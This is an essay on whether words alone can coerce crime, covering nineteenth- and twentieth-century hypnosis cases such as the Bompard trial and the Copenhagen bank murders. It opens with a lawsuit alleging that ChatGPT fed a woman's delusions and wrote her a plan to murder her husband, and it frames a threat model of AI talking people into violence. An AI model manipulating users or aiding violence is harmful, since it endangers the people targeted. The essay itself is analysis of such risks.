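# Limits of verbal coercion: hypnosis, crime and AI manipulation

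## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Verbal coercion means using words alone, without force or a credible threat, to get a person to do something they would otherwise refuse. The disputed claim is that a speaker can talk a person who has no wish to hurt anyone into killing, robbing or maiming. This is a much stronger claim than that a good talker can sell someone a bad car, which few people doubt.

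For most of its history, this claim was about hypnosis. A French commission of enquiry concluded in 1784 that "magnetic" treatment, an early relative of hypnosis, must be dangerous to morality. In 1856 the Roman Inquisition warned bishops that some subjects were completely under the magnetiser's control. James Braid, who had studied the phenomena more closely than either body, wrote in 1843 that crime by hypnotic suggestion was impossible. The psychiatrist Martin Orne collected these verdicts in *Antisocial Behavior and Hypnosis* (1962) and judged the question still open. Two French schools, at Nancy and at the Salpêtrière hospital in Paris, had begun to dispute it some eighty years earlier.

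People now ask this question about chatbots. Hindustan Times' *'She didn't act alone'* (2026) reports that in November 2026 James Gates of North Carolina sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over an alleged poisoning that he had survived the year before. The complaint, as summarized in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, alleges that ChatGPT fuelled his wife's delusions that he was abusive and then wrote her a "personalized plan" for murdering him. OpenAI says it has banned the user and is cooperating with the police, according to Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI*. Others have made similar allegations. According to the headline of Tom's Guide's *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him*, people have accused the chatbot of abetting ten homicides in under two years, a count that includes this failed attempt. Such cases bear on one threat model, meaning a stated account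 of who could cause a harm, by what steps and under what conditions. In this threat model, an AI system with no body causes violence by talking humans into committing it.

### Suggestion and hypnosis

A suggestion is a statement or instruction meant to produce a belief, a feeling or an act without argument or threat. "Your arm is getting too heavy to lift" is a suggestion, since the speaker gives the listener no reason to believe it. *Italian adaptation of the Multidimensional Iowa Suggestibility Scale (MISS)* similarly defines suggestion as communication that changes people's opinions or behaviour without involving rational thinking.

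Hypnosis is harder to define. In 2014, Division 30 of the American Psychological Association, its hypnosis society, defined it as a state of consciousness with focused attention, reduced peripheral awareness and a heightened capacity to respond to suggestion. Lynn, Green and colleagues (2015), in *Grounding Hypnosis in Science*, objected that a harsh police interrogation would fit that description. They preferred an older definition of hypnosis as a procedure in which a professional suggests that someone experience changes in sensation, perception, thought or behaviour. They also pointed out that motivated people can produce nearly all the classic hypnotic responses, including hallucinations and amnesia, without any hypnotic induction. Peter (2024), in *Hypnosis in psychotherapy, psychosomatics and medicine. A brief overview*, argues that brain imaging has shown the responses of good subjects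 to be more than mere compliance. Both could be right, since the experience may be real even if the induction is unnecessary.

Hypnosis can be defined neutrally as a procedure, and the state that many researchers think it produces, in which a willing person responds to suggestions and feels that the responses happen by themselves. This experience of involuntariness is the central feature of all hypnotic responding, according to *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis*. But Orne noted that a subject may feel completely controlled and still be quite able to end the hypnosis when the hypnotist asks for something disagreeable. So a defendant who says "I could not stop myself" may be sincere, but his statement is weak evidence that he could not have stopped.

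If Lynn and colleagues are right about induction, the old hypnosis experiments are also evidence about ordinary talk. We could then usefully compare them with chatbot conversations without first showing that chatbots put users into a trance.

A posthypnotic suggestion is an instruction that the hypnotist gives during hypnosis for the subject to carry out after waking. Orne once watched a counsellor at a boys' camp give one to a kitchen worker, telling him to walk into the camp director's Sunday service the next day and announce loudly that the director's mustache looked atrocious and had to go. The man did so with great self-assurance.

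People differ widely in how they respond to hypnotic suggestion. Researchers call this trait hypnotisability and measure it by giving a standard induction and counting the suggestions that take effect. About 10–15% of people score high, another 10–15% score low and the rest fall in between, according to *Hypnosis as a Mechanism of Emotion Regulation and Self-Integration*, and a person's score stays fairly stable through life. Peter adds that only high scorers can show harder phenomena, such as paralysis, hallucinations or a false identity. Any technique that depended on these would therefore fail with most people.

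### What verbal coercion is not

Suppose a man wants his brother to burn down a neighbour's barn. He could try persuasion, giving reasons that the brother can check and reject. He could try manipulation, which works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses. He might invent a story that the neighbour keeps weapons there for an attack on the family, or nag, or play on old guilt. He could threaten to report the brother's tax fraud. If he were the brother's commanding officer, he could give an order, and the brother might obey because he thinks that officers have the right to command and will carry the blame. Or the brother may have wanted the barn gone for months and need only practical help with the plan.

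In the purest case of verbal coercion, the brother has no wish to burn the barn, knows that it is arson, has nothing to fear from refusing, and burns it anyway because of what the man said. Manipulation and orders can also be verbal coercion if the brother would have refused without them. Threats are excluded because fear explains the act, persuasion because the brother has changed his mind for reasons he can examine, and practical help because there was no refusal to overcome. The Gates complaint mixes influence with practical help, the two things that most need separating. Feeding a woman's delusions about her husband influences what she wants, while writing her a plan helps her do something she already wants to do.

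Philosophers would find the phrase "verbal coercion" odd. They usually define coercion, as Kiener writes in *Coercion*, as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions, and a threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if he does not comply. The standard example is the robber's "Your money or your life". A victim who hands over the wallet has acted sensibly. In verbal coercion, a person also does something he did not want to do, but without the threat that normally explains such an act, so it needs another explanation.

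The border with manipulation is blurred. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in politics*, describes manipulation as getting someone to do what he was not initially inclined to do. This covers a very wide range of influence, most of it far weaker than getting someone to do what he would flatly refuse. Philosophers disagree about what these cases have in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts their accounts into three groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. It gives hypnosis as an example of influence that would bypass a person's reasoning entirely if it worked as popularly portrayed, which it almost certainly does not.

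### Sufficient, necessary and contributing causes

The old debate got stuck because each side could explain away any result that contradicted it. Orne (1972), in *Can a hypnotized subject be compelled to carry out otherwise unacceptable behavior?*, describes both positions. The psychologist W. R. Wells held that a subject who refused a criminal suggestion had not been hypnotised deeply enough, or that the hypnotist's technique was poor, while the psychiatrist Milton Erickson held that a subject who complied had wanted to do it all along.

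The claim that words caused an act can mean three things. Words are sufficient for an act if they bring it about regardless of the listener's wishes, history or relationship with the speaker. They are necessary if the listener would not have committed the act without them. They contribute to the act if they make it more likely.

Orne thought the experts agreed on the first claim, that without a meaningful relationship, hypnosis is not enough to force anyone into a repugnant act. He found no good evidence on the second, because every case that seemed to implicate hypnosis also contained something else that could explain the crime. He accepted that hypnosis might contribute, as a couple of drinks or a group of friends might, and guessed that its influence was weaker than that of friends. He argued that part of the effect of a few drinks comes from knowing that one has been drinking, which people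 treat as permission to misbehave, and that being "under hypnosis" can give the same permission.

He also observed that most vandalism would not happen without the group, and that no court acquits a vandal for that reason. So even if someone's words were necessary for a crime, the criminal may still have been able to refuse.

The third claim needs a number. Added risk is the probability of the act with the words, minus its probability without them:

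added risk = P(act, with the words) − P(act, without the words)

In an invented example, ten thousand lonely, angry people spend a month talking to a chatbot that flatters their grievances, and three of them attack someone. Another ten thousand people, alike in every other way, spend the month without it, and two of them attack someone. (These are meant as true rates; with real counts this small, the difference could easily be luck.) The added risk is 3/10,000 − 2/10,000, or 1 in 10,000. The chatbot's words were not sufficient to cause an attack, since 9,997 people read them and attacked nobody. Yet at least one of the three attacks in the first group would not have happened without the chatbot, and possibly all three, if it also dissuaded two people who would otherwise have attacked someone.

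Nobody could tell from the chat logs which attack that was, because the chatbot would be encouraging the attacker in all three. A risk this small still matters at scale, since 1 in 10,000 across ten million such users comes to a thousand extra attacks.

The fictional hypnotist has a far larger effect, raising a listener's probability of committing murder from close to 0 to close to 1. The two effects need separate evidence, because a small added risk among angry people could exist even if no hypnotist could have the larger effect.

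### Five questions for every case

1. Did the person already intend the harm? Orne separated acts that a person finds repugnant from acts that he half wants to commit and only needs an excuse for. The kitchen worker probably enjoyed insulting a pompous director at no risk to himself. Where the wish exists already, a slight push is enough, and a dare or a drink might have done as well as hypnosis.

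2. Did he or she understand the act as harmful? A hypnotist might hand a subject a gun, tell him that it is a cigarette lighter and have him light a cigarette with the barrel pointing at his head. This is Orne's example. A subject who pulled the trigger would have been deceived about the act, and his unwillingness to die would never have come into play. The setting can mislead as well. A legitimising context, such as a laboratory or a police inquiry, makes a harmful request seem permitted or safe. When Orne asked casual acquaintances to do him a favour and perform five push-ups, they tended to ask "Why?" People who had agreed to take part in an experiment asked "Where?" Psychologists use the term demand characteristics for the cues that tell subjects what an experimenter expects and that he will keep them safe.

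3. What tie existed to the speaker? It may come from a role, as between doctor and patient, or from a personal history, as between lovers. In the legal cases that he reviewed, Orne found no crime under hypnosis without a long and intense relationship, strong enough to explain the events by itself. A chatbot that someone has confided in every night for months may have a tie of this kind too, and a stranger's single message does not.

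4. What was the person's mental state beforehand? Psychosis, drink, grief and isolation can all raise the probability of violence before anyone says a word. They can also change what the act means to the person, since someone who believes that her husband is plotting against her may see an attack on him as self-defence. In the Gates case a great deal turns on whether the alleged delusions came before the conversations.

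5. What comparison shows what would have happened without the words? Orne insisted on comparing hypnosis with a plain request from the same person in the same relationship. In his lectures he would tell one student to take off his shoes and another to swap neckties with his neighbour, and no student ever refused. Had they been hypnotised, he remarked, the audience would have marvelled at the hypnotist's power. For experiments he proposed a stricter comparison, the simulator: a subject who is not hypnotised but has instructions to act as if he were, so that the experimenter cannot tell the two groups apart. A criminal case comes with no such group. What remains is weaker evidence, such as what the accused wrote or did before meeting the speaker, which earlier requests he turned down, and how other people behaved after hearing much the same words.

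## The staged crimes of the 1880s and the trial of Gabrielle Bompard

The French dispute over hypnosis and crime began as a disagreement about what hypnosis is. Hippolyte Bernheim, a hospital physician at Nancy, taught that it is a normal state, close to ordinary sleep, in which people take up suggestions more readily than usual. He claimed he could influence nine in ten patients on his wards, including those with tuberculosis or kidney disease. His colleague Ambroise Liébeault reported only 27 failures among a thousand people in 1880. In *Murder under hypnosis*, Harris (1985) counts only four members of the Nancy school, including Jules Liégeois, a professor of administrative law.

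Liégeois worked out what Bernheim's view would mean for the courts. If nearly everyone can be hypnotised, and a deeply hypnotised person carries out suggestions like an automaton, then a criminal could have strangers sign false wills or poison a family for him. In 1884 Liégeois advised people who talk in their sleep not to gaze too long at a stranger when alone with him in a railway compartment.

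In Paris, at the Salpêtrière hospital, the neurologist Jean-Martin Charcot taught nearly the opposite. He thought that hypnosis was an artificial illness and that only hysterics, or people becoming hysterics, could enter it. Hysteria was a diagnosis that covered fits, paralyses and loss of feeling for which doctors could find no bodily damage. Charcot held that full hypnosis had three stages with physical signs that nobody could fake, and in ten years he found about a dozen patients who showed them. His pupil Gilles de la Tourette applied this to crime in *L'Épilogue d'un procès célèbre*, a gloating pamphlet of 1891. He wrote that a hypnotist could rape a hypnotised woman, and that such cases had come to court. But he argued that murder by suggestion had never happened outside the laboratory, because at the fatal moment the subject would have a hysterical attack instead of obeying.

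The Paris school's view that hypnosis belongs to nervous disease was already hard to defend. Gilles de la Tourette went through 105 of Bernheim's cases and counted 70 as nervous patients, which he took as proof of that view. But Bernheim had also hypnotized the other 35, who had rheumatism, stomach complaints or assorted pains.

### The staged crimes

Liégeois tried to demonstrate the danger by staging crimes with fake weapons in front of lawyers and doctors. In one session he hypnotised a woman known to be a good subject and told her that on waking she would shoot a man who had supposedly insulted her. He said he wanted to learn whether investigators could afterwards discover who had given the suggestion. So he took it for granted that a hypnotist could make someone commit murder.

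The Paris doctors staged much the same scenes. Gilles de la Tourette described two of them in an 1887 book. In one, a patient called H. E. had been complaining about how a junior doctor treated her. The hypnotist told her under hypnosis to shoot him and gave her a ruler, calling it a pistol. Once awake, she refused to give it back, waited until the doctor was close enough and "fired". She then explained coolly that he had treated her badly, which was the complaint she had already been making before she was hypnotized.

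His other subject was Blanche Wittman, Charcot's most famous patient. In June 1884, before an audience that included the playwright Jules Claretie, Gilles de la Tourette hypnotised her and told her that when she woke she would poison a certain Mr G. She refused, saying that Mr G. had done nothing to her and that she was not a criminal. Gilles de la Tourette then told her that Mr G. was to blame for her quarrel with a Mrs R. She doubted this, but after he insisted, she said she had no poison and asked about using a knife or a gun instead. He thought a gun would be too noisy. He poured a glass of beer, pretended to add poison, and told her to forget who had given the order.

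Wittman woke, chatted with Claretie, remarked on the heat and offered Mr G. the beer. He said he was not thirsty but would drink it in exchange for a kiss. She drew back, smiled and let him kiss her. To reassure him, she raised the glass to her own lips, taking care not to drink. He drank and collapsed. A mock investigator then questioned her, and she denied everything, arguing that she could hardly have poisoned a glass she had used herself.

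The most important part of this scene happened before she woke, when a command alone failed and she gave way only after the hypnotist lied to her about the victim. In this report's terms, the scene therefore involves manipulation as well as hypnosis, and nobody tried the same lie on her while she was awake. It is also unclear whether she believed the beer was poisoned, since she would have avoided swallowing it either way if she was playing a poisoner well.

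Another incident at the same hospital suggests that she was acting. The psychologist Pierre Janet described it in 1889, and Orne retold it in 1972 as evidence that hypnotised people keep track of reality. A deeply hypnotised woman, performing for magistrates and other dignitaries, had stabbed people with rubber daggers and given them powdered sugar as poison. After the guests left, the students who stayed to wake her suggested that she was alone and would undress. She woke at once and did not undress. In a later account, Janet identified her as "Witt.", apparently Wittman herself, and wrote that when the students told her to undress for a bath, she had a violent hysterical attack instead.

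Orne's reading is that at some level she could tell a pretend crime from a real embarrassment. This is plausible, and it greatly weakens the staged murders as evidence that hypnosis can make someone kill, since a person who knows that the dagger is rubber has not agreed to kill anyone. But the story doesn't show much more than that. The second request came from students, after the important visitors had left, so the setting had changed along with the act. Modesty is also different from unwillingness to kill. Nor did every subject respond the same way. Harris records that the forensic physician Paul Brouardel later told a court about two hysterics whom a hypnotist had asked to undress, only one of whom had held back.

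Bernheim's own criticism of Charcot was a good argument against these demonstrations. He held that Charcot's three stages were an artefact, produced by patients who had learned what the doctors expected. Janet came to agree. He wrote that Charcot never hypnotised anyone himself, and that assistants had already hypnotised the patients a hundred times before he saw them and had unwittingly trained them to change state at his signal. Yet Bernheim did not apply the same suspicion to the subjects who committed staged murders for Liégeois. Both hospitals were full of what are now called demand characteristics, cues from which subjects infer what is expected of them. The British physician John Milne Bramwell remarked that Bernheim thought the hysterics of the Salpêtrière very clever and those of Nancy too stupid to see through a farce.

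Charcot also published practical objections in 1890. He argued that some subjects refuse outright, and that suitable ones are rare and take long training. The most serious problem for a would-be murderer, in his view, was that the subject cannot adapt. If the victim fails to appear at the appointed hour, the subject will have a fit or start raving rather than come back the next day. No sensible criminal, he concluded, would risk execution by relying on such a person. The point about training is fair, but the claim that subjects cannot adapt is hard to reconcile with Wittman, who met an unexpected refusal and an unexpected demand for a kiss and still got Mr G. to drink the beer.

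A real crime would have settled the matter, and the Paris school kept asking the Nancy school for one. Liégeois replied in 1889 that he obviously could not produce a real corpse just to make his opponents take suggestion seriously. That August, at the first international congress on hypnotism in Paris, his best example was Annette G., who had stolen a cheap cotton blanket and whose lawyer said she had acted under suggestion. Charcot had her on his ward and found that nobody could hypnotise her. She was a morphine addict who had been trying to pay for her drug.

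### The murder of Gouffé

Toussaint-Augustin Gouffé, a Paris bailiff, had disappeared on 26 July, a few days before the congress. On 13 August a decomposing body was found in the undergrowth at Millery, near Lyon, and the pathologist Alexandre Lacassagne eventually identified it as Gouffé's. The Paris police found their suspects by luck. Late in November, according to Executed Today's *1891 Michel Eyraud bailiff strangler* (2015), an acquaintance of Gouffé's mentioned to the detective Goron that another man, Michel Eyraud, had vanished at about the same time. Eyraud was a married man of forty-six, a former distiller who had recently been the agent of a bankrupt firm. His mistress, Gabrielle Bompard, had vanished with him.

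According to the prosecution's account of the killing, Bompard, who was twenty-two when the case came to trial, lured Gouffé to a flat in the rue Tronson-Ducoudray and sat him on a chaise longue. As if playing, she slipped the cord of her dressing gown round his neck and hooked it to a rope. Eyraud, hidden behind a curtain, pulled the other end. They put the body in a trunk that she had bought in London, took it south, dumped it and fled to America.

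Some details of the killing were never certain. Harris notes that both defendants insisted they had meant only to rob Gouffé. Bompard denied ever putting the cord on him and said that Eyraud had strangled him with his bare hands, and the body was too decayed for the autopsy to prove a hanging. The court gave their denials little weight because the apparatus in the flat pointed to a plan. The proceeds were a hundred-franc gold piece, a fifty-franc note, a watch and chain, a ring with two small diamonds and a tortoiseshell pince-nez.

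In January 1890 Bompard gave herself up at a Paris police station. She told the story without remorse, more like a surprised bystander than an accomplice. When the police took her by train to see where the body had lain, she blew kisses to the crowds at the stations. The examining magistrate thought her mental state suspicious and appointed three experts: Brouardel, Auguste Motet and the psychiatrist Gilbert Ballet.

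They found that Bompard had a stunted moral sense, normal intelligence, and mild hysteria with rare, slight attacks. They concluded that she knew right from wrong and that there was no evidence anyone had constrained her. The day after they finished, Brouardel read in the *Revue de l'Hypnotisme* that Bernheim, who had never met her, thought she had acted under suggestion.

Bernheim argued that Bompard was naturally so suggestible that Eyraud had no need to hypnotise her. She had given herself to a much older, worn-out swindler who exploited her and perhaps beat her, and she had docilely gone along with whatever he proposed, even sewing the sack for the corpse. The experts went back to test whether she could be hypnotised and found that she could, though she went under by way of a hysterical attack. But she had also repeatedly told the investigators that Eyraud had never managed to hypnotise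 her.

### The trial

The trial opened on 16 December 1890. The Spectator reported that the judge had received five thousand applications for eighty seats. Each prisoner blamed the other for instigating the murder. Bompard's side added that Eyraud had hypnotised her. Eyraud's lawyer answered that Eyraud was the puppet and Bompard had conceived the crime. Harris notes that the lawyer based his plea largely on the moral weakness that love had produced in Eyraud.

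Bernheim had broken a leg, so Liégeois came in his place, at the request of Bompard's counsel. He could describe many crimes staged in the laboratory but, as Gilles de la Tourette observed with satisfaction, he had added no real cases since the congress. His theory went further than Bernheim's. He testified that Eyraud had put Bompard into a "second state", a kind of sleepwalking in which a person looks awake and later remembers nothing. He said she had committed the crime in that state, wholly unconscious of what she was doing, and could not remember the hypnosis because Eyraud had forbidden her to.

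Brouardel rebutted this with the doctrine of Bernheim's own Nancy school, which taught that a somnambulist goes straight to the suggested act like a falling stone, with no initiative. But in the weeks before the murder, Bompard had rented a small flat in the rue de Berne, haggled over the terms and paid a deposit. She had travelled to London to join Eyraud, come back alone, gone over again to fetch him, and then rented the second flat with him. She would have had to be sleepwalking the whole time. She also remembered the crime in extraordinary detail, despite the claim that she had been forbidden to remember it. A hypnotist able to erase memories would have first erased his own part in the murder.

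A doctor named Sacreste, who had known Bompard earlier in Lille, had hypnotised her and suggested during the sessions that she behave herself, but she did not. Sacreste told the court that two influences had acted on her, his own and that of a Lille merchant who was leading her astray. Brouardel replied that she had naturally followed the suggestion she found more agreeable, and that he had never claimed anything else.

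These objections work well against Liégeois's claim that Bompard acted as a sleepwalker. They are weaker against Bernheim's original claim that Eyraud dominated a pliable young woman without any trance, since a dominated person can still rent flats and haggle. Brouardel conceded part of that claim, saying that when two people live together one has a certain influence over the other, but he objected that the Nancy school called every influence suggestion. In his book, Bernheim attributed one famous murderer's crime to a scene the murderer had read as a child in a popular novel. He also explained a Madame Fenayrou's part in a killing by suggestions from her lover and then from her husband. If any influence counts as suggestion, knowing that a crime was suggested doesn't tell us whether the criminal could have refused.

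By the end of the trial, even Bompard's lawyer had dropped the Nancy theory. He told the jury that she had stepped forward with the cord, intending to carry out Eyraud's order, but was unable to do it and collapsed in a nervous attack, and that Eyraud then strangled Gouffé himself. Although this was only a lawyer's claim, it delighted Gilles de la Tourette, because the Salpêtrière school had predicted that such an attack would interrupt the crime.

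Eyraud was guillotined, and Bompard was sentenced to twenty years' hard labour. The public prosecutor, Jules Quesnay de Beaurepaire, had demanded death for Eyraud but left the jurors to consider Bompard's age, poor education and way of life, so her lighter sentence is not evidence that they partly believed the claim of hypnosis.

The prosecutor told the court that under hypnosis the will was "subordinated, but not abolished". A week after its report on the opening, The Spectator declared the theory of criminal suggestion finished, arguing that if the plea failed for so good a hypnotic subject, it would never succeed for anyone. But if Eyraud never hypnotised Bompard, her conviction does not show what would happen to someone whom a criminal did hypnotise. Much of the magazine's argument was that the law must not excuse weak-willed people, because they need the fear of punishment to help them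 resist stronger ones. That may be sound policy, but it is not evidence about what a hypnotist can do.

Édgar Bérillon, who edited the *Revue de l'Hypnotisme* and whom Gilles de la Tourette thought Nancy would not suspect of bias, judged that the school had suffered a legal defeat in a battle it had no need to fight. It should wait, he wrote, for a crime that plainly resulted from suggestion. (Courts in Heidelberg and Copenhagen later convicted men of having arranged such crimes.)

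The Paris experts also had their own interests in the case. Harris finds that they worked to have Bompard condemned as vehemently as the prosecution did, and she links the debate to fears about women's sexuality, crowds and political radicalism that had little to do with Gouffé's murder. The doctors were also campaigning against the stage hypnotists and lay healers whom they blamed for spreading hysteria, and the trial helped their cause. A law of 30 November 1892 banned amateur practitioners and gave physicians a monopoly over healing. The campaign relied on the claim that hypnosis was dangerous, while the case against Bompard required the experts to deny that it could be used to make someone commit murder. Charcot reconciled the two positions by arguing that the danger was to the patient's health.

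### What moved Bompard

None of these interests alters the evidence about Bompard herself, which points away from hypnosis on most of the five questions. She had helped to prepare a crime for weeks. If she and Eyraud were telling the truth, she intended a robbery, so it is doubtful that she was willing to kill, but she was clearly willing to do harm. Nobody had tricked her about what they were doing. She didn't think the rope was a toy or the bailiff an actor. In this respect her case is the opposite of Wittman's.

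Bompard was close to Eyraud, and he may have beaten her, though this was only Bernheim's guess. If the beatings happened, fear might explain some of her obedience, and words alone would not explain all of it. Her mental state is harder to judge. The experts based their finding of a "stunted moral sense" largely on how she talked and behaved after the murder, and people who had known her in Lille disagreed about whether she was wicked or unbalanced. If she lacked scruples, hypnosis would also be less necessary as an explanation, because there would have been less resistance to overcome.

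No one can say what she would have done without Eyraud's words. She would probably not have killed this bailiff in this flat, so his influence may well have been necessary in the sense of the previous section. There is less reason to think that hypnosis was necessary. Sacreste hypnotised her and could not get her to behave, while Eyraud, who by her own account never hypnotised her, got her help with a murder. This is the closest the case comes to a comparison, and it is a loose one, because reforming someone's habits may be harder than recruiting her for a robbery. But her statement about Eyraud deserves weight, since it undercut her best defence. Liégeois could explain it away only by supposing a perfect amnesia, in which case no testimony from her could have counted against his view.

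### The shooting of Gilles de la Tourette

On the evening of 6 December 1893, a twenty-nine-year-old woman named Rose Kamper called at Gilles de la Tourette's house in the rue de l'Université and waited for him to come home. She told him that she had been hypnotised many times, that it had left her destitute, and that she wanted fifty francs. He vaguely recognised her from sessions at the hospital and asked for her name and address, but she only asked for the money again. As he went to the door, she fired three shots, one of which hit him in the back of the head. She then sat quietly in the waiting room until people came. The wound was slight, and that same night he wrote to a journalist friend about what a strange story it was.

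Rumours of a hypnotic murder attempt began at once, and a colleague, Georges Guinon, quickly published an article to stop them. Kamper's account seemed to support the rumours. She said that someone had hypnotised her at a distance, that her will was gone, and that another person inside her had pushed her to shoot. She also believed that Gilles de la Tourette was in love with her and that she was in communication with the Tsar. She had already spent time in an asylum and had sent threatening letters to another man. Days before the shooting, Gilles de la Tourette had attacked the Nancy school in a newspaper interview, which may have provoked her.

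Kamper described what it felt like just as a true victim of criminal suggestion might have, but there is no sign that anyone had told her to shoot. If hypnosis contributed, it probably supplied the content of her delusion, since she had sat through real sessions at the Salpêtrière and could use them to explain the feeling that someone else was directing her. Brouardel and Ballet, who had declared Bompard responsible for her acts, examined Kamper with the psychiatrist Jules Falret and found her insane. She went back to the asylum without a trial and later attacked a nurse there with a fork.

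## Two convictions for crime by hypnosis: Heidelberg and Copenhagen

After the Bompard trial, believers in crime by suggestion still needed a case in which one person had repeatedly hypnotised another, who had then tried to kill. A case in Heidelberg in the 1930s seemed to fit, as did one in Copenhagen in the 1950s. In each case a doctor later hypnotised the alleged victim and wrote a book arguing that hypnosis had caused the crimes. The two books contain far more detail about the hypnosis than anyone had about Bompard, but much of it came from the alleged victims while they were under hypnosis.

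### Heidelberg

A young woman from the country met Franz Walter on a train. He said he was a healer and offered to treat her vague complaints. According to Orne's summary, over the following years he took a great deal of money from her for the treatment, slept with her and had her sleep with a series of his friends. She also repeatedly tried to kill her husband, and said afterwards that Walter had told her to do so while she was under hypnosis.

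The German physician Ludwig Mayer believed her and published the case in 1937. Hurwitz (1963), in *Det menneskelige Ansvar*, a Danish collection of essays on law and crime, rated Mayer's book the most searching professional study of a real case up to then. Mayer portrayed her as a woman of blameless morals whom Walter had kept under hypnotic influence for years. He also thought Walter had protected himself with blocks, suggestions meant to stop any other hypnotist from undoing his work.

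Mayer learned what Walter had supposedly told her largely by hypnotising her again. Orne considered memories obtained this way unreliable, because people in deep hypnosis often invent details without realising it and sometimes lie on purpose. He described how a hypnotist might suggest that a patient forget a session, leaving a gap in her memory that she later notices and, if she is imaginative, fills, quite possibly with something sexual. A doctor who hypnotises her again can make this worse if he expects to find hidden commands, because his questions may suggest them.

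Mayer's theory of blocks also left little room for contrary evidence. If the woman remembered no order to kill, Mayer could say that Walter's blocks were still working, and if she remembered one, he could say that he had got past them. Liégeois had protected his account of Bompard in much the same way, by supposing that Eyraud had ordered her to forget. Other people could in principle confirm the payments, the affairs and the attempts on her husband's life, but only Walter and the woman knew what he had said to her in private. Orne complained that Mayer had not even attempted a psychiatric evaluation of Walter.

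The psychiatrist Bürger-Prinz attacked Mayer's conclusions in 1938, and Mayer replied at length. Bürger-Prinz thought the woman might simply have been under the strong influence of a lover. He argued that what she told her doctors under hypnosis could be false or distorted, and that it freed her from moral and legal responsibility. Even if Walter had hypnotised her systematically, nobody knew how far she had gone along with the treatment and its aims. Hurwitz, who reports both sides, found the criticism hard to reconcile with several details in the file, but he conceded that experts had found room for doubt even in the best documented case.

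Bürger-Prinz suspected the woman's motives. But even if she was honest, Mayer's method could have led her to remember orders that Walter never gave.

It is also unclear what the court convicted Walter of. Hurwitz writes that people considered it proved by the medical evidence that Walter had induced the attempts on the husband. Orne writes that the convictions were for grand larceny and practising medicine without a licence, and that there is no proof Walter ever suggested murder. If Orne is right, the court convicted Walter of swindling a patient, and the case is famous as attempted murder by hypnosis because of Mayer's book. But Orne got the Danish verdict wrong, so his account of the German one is not decisive.

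### The robbery on Nørrebrogade

On the morning of 29 March 1951, Palle Hardrup, a young man in overalls and ski goggles, cycled to a bank on Nørrebrogade in Copenhagen. He fired a shot into the ceiling, threw a bag to the cashier and shouted for money. When the cashier hesitated for a few seconds, Hardrup shot him, then turned and shot the branch manager. Both men died. Lindblad retraces Hardrup's route with Frederik Strand, who runs the Police Museum, in *Hypnosemordene*, a podcast from the Danish National Museum.

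Hardrup rode into a side street and sat in a stairwell until the police came. His calm puzzled them. He admitted the robbery at once and said that a guardian spirit had made him do it. The next day a man named Bjørn Schouw Nielsen rang the police to say that the bicycle was his.

The two men got to know each other in Horsens State Prison, where both were serving sentences for their part in the German occupation. Hardrup had belonged to HIPO, a hated auxiliary police force that worked for the Germans. Nielsen, who was older, had served briefly on the Eastern Front. In cell 303 they did yoga at night and hypnotised each other. Other prisoners talked about the strange power Nielsen had gained over Hardrup, and around forty prisoners and guards later told the police about it.

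In *A book review of Reiter, Antisocial or criminal acts and hypnosis*, Orne (1960) retells what Hardrup later said about those years. Hardrup had come to prison disillusioned and depressed. Nielsen hypnotised him deeply and taught him to renounce material things. Nielsen also let himself be put into trances, and during one of them a guardian spirit called X spoke through him. X said that this was Hardrup's last reincarnation and that he would be damned for ever if he disobeyed. Hardrup believed this, and in time he took Nielsen for the voice of X even when neither man was in a trance. He also sometimes saw and heard X when Nielsen was not there.

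At Nielsen's request, he broke off his other friendships, handed over his watch and became a vegetarian, which let Nielsen eat both men's meat rations. X gave him the mission of unifying Scandinavia. To prepare, he practised crimes in his imagination, including murdering his mother, on the theory that ordinary morality did not bind a man with such a mission.

Once both men were free, Nielsen introduced Hardrup to a girl and told him to marry her, but demanded to sleep with her first. When she resisted, Hardrup said he would not marry her unless she agreed, and she gave in. Hardrup then gave most of his wages to Nielsen. The two men also set up a political party with a well-known Danish Nazi, Ejner Vaaben. The party needed money, and in 1950 Hardrup robbed a bank and gave Nielsen the proceeds. The robbery on Nørrebrogade was his second.

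### Reiter's theory

The first psychiatrist to examine Hardrup, Max Schmidt, diagnosed paranoid schizophrenia. Early in 1952, Hardrup changed his account and said the guardian spirit was really Nielsen. A new psychiatric examination dropped the schizophrenia diagnosis and concluded that Nielsen had influenced him, partly by hypnosis.

Paul Reiter, the psychiatrist who argued this most fully, hypnotised Hardrup himself and published the case as a book in 1958. He believed that Nielsen had used hypnosis to change Hardrup's character gradually, creating a second personality that would commit crimes for him. Reiter accepted that Nielsen had used other kinds of influence, but wrote that "without hypnosis all the other influences would have been in vain". He concluded that a skilful hypnotist could train another person into a tool and run no risk of discovery, even though Nielsen had been caught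 and sentenced to life in prison.

Hurwitz had described a similar route to crime in an essay he published before the trial. He doubted that anyone could hypnotise a normal person into murder, arson or theft against his will. But he thought that hypnosis repeated over a long time could become a kind of training that wore down a person's inhibitions, especially if the hypnotist made the crime appear to serve an ideal or an overwhelming devotion. He added that much the same thing happens without hypnosis, particularly where one person depends on another sexually. This matters for Reiter's claim because, if devotion alone can wear down a person's inhibitions, Nielsen's other influences might well have been enough without hypnosis.

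Orne called Reiter's book probably the best single study of a criminal case involving hypnosis, but rejected most of its reasoning. Reiter had hardly any contact with Nielsen, and his account of what passed between Nielsen and Hardrup came almost entirely from Hardrup under hypnosis. Reiter trusted it because it agreed with the evidence and because he had given Hardrup a hypnotic suggestion that he could not lie. Orne accepted the first reason but rejected the second, since people can resist hypnotic suggestions. He also pointed out that Nielsen was supposed to have blocked Hardrup from going into a trance with anyone else. Reiter had hypnotised Hardrup, so the blocks had failed.

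The match between Hardrup's story and the evidence also proves less than it seems to. Police could check that a robbery took place, that money changed hands and that the two men had shared a cell, but Hardrup already knew these facts and would have got them right in any version of the story. The disputed part was what Nielsen had told him to do under hypnosis, and police had little to check that against.

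Little is known about Nielsen's side of the relationship. Reiter presented him as a masterful criminal who moulded Hardrup for profit, but also found that Nielsen had low average intelligence and Hardrup high intelligence. Orne thought that the two men might have shared the delusion, and that nobody had established whether Nielsen was using X to get money or believed in X himself. He may have done both, and the meat rations suggest that he at least knew he was benefiting.

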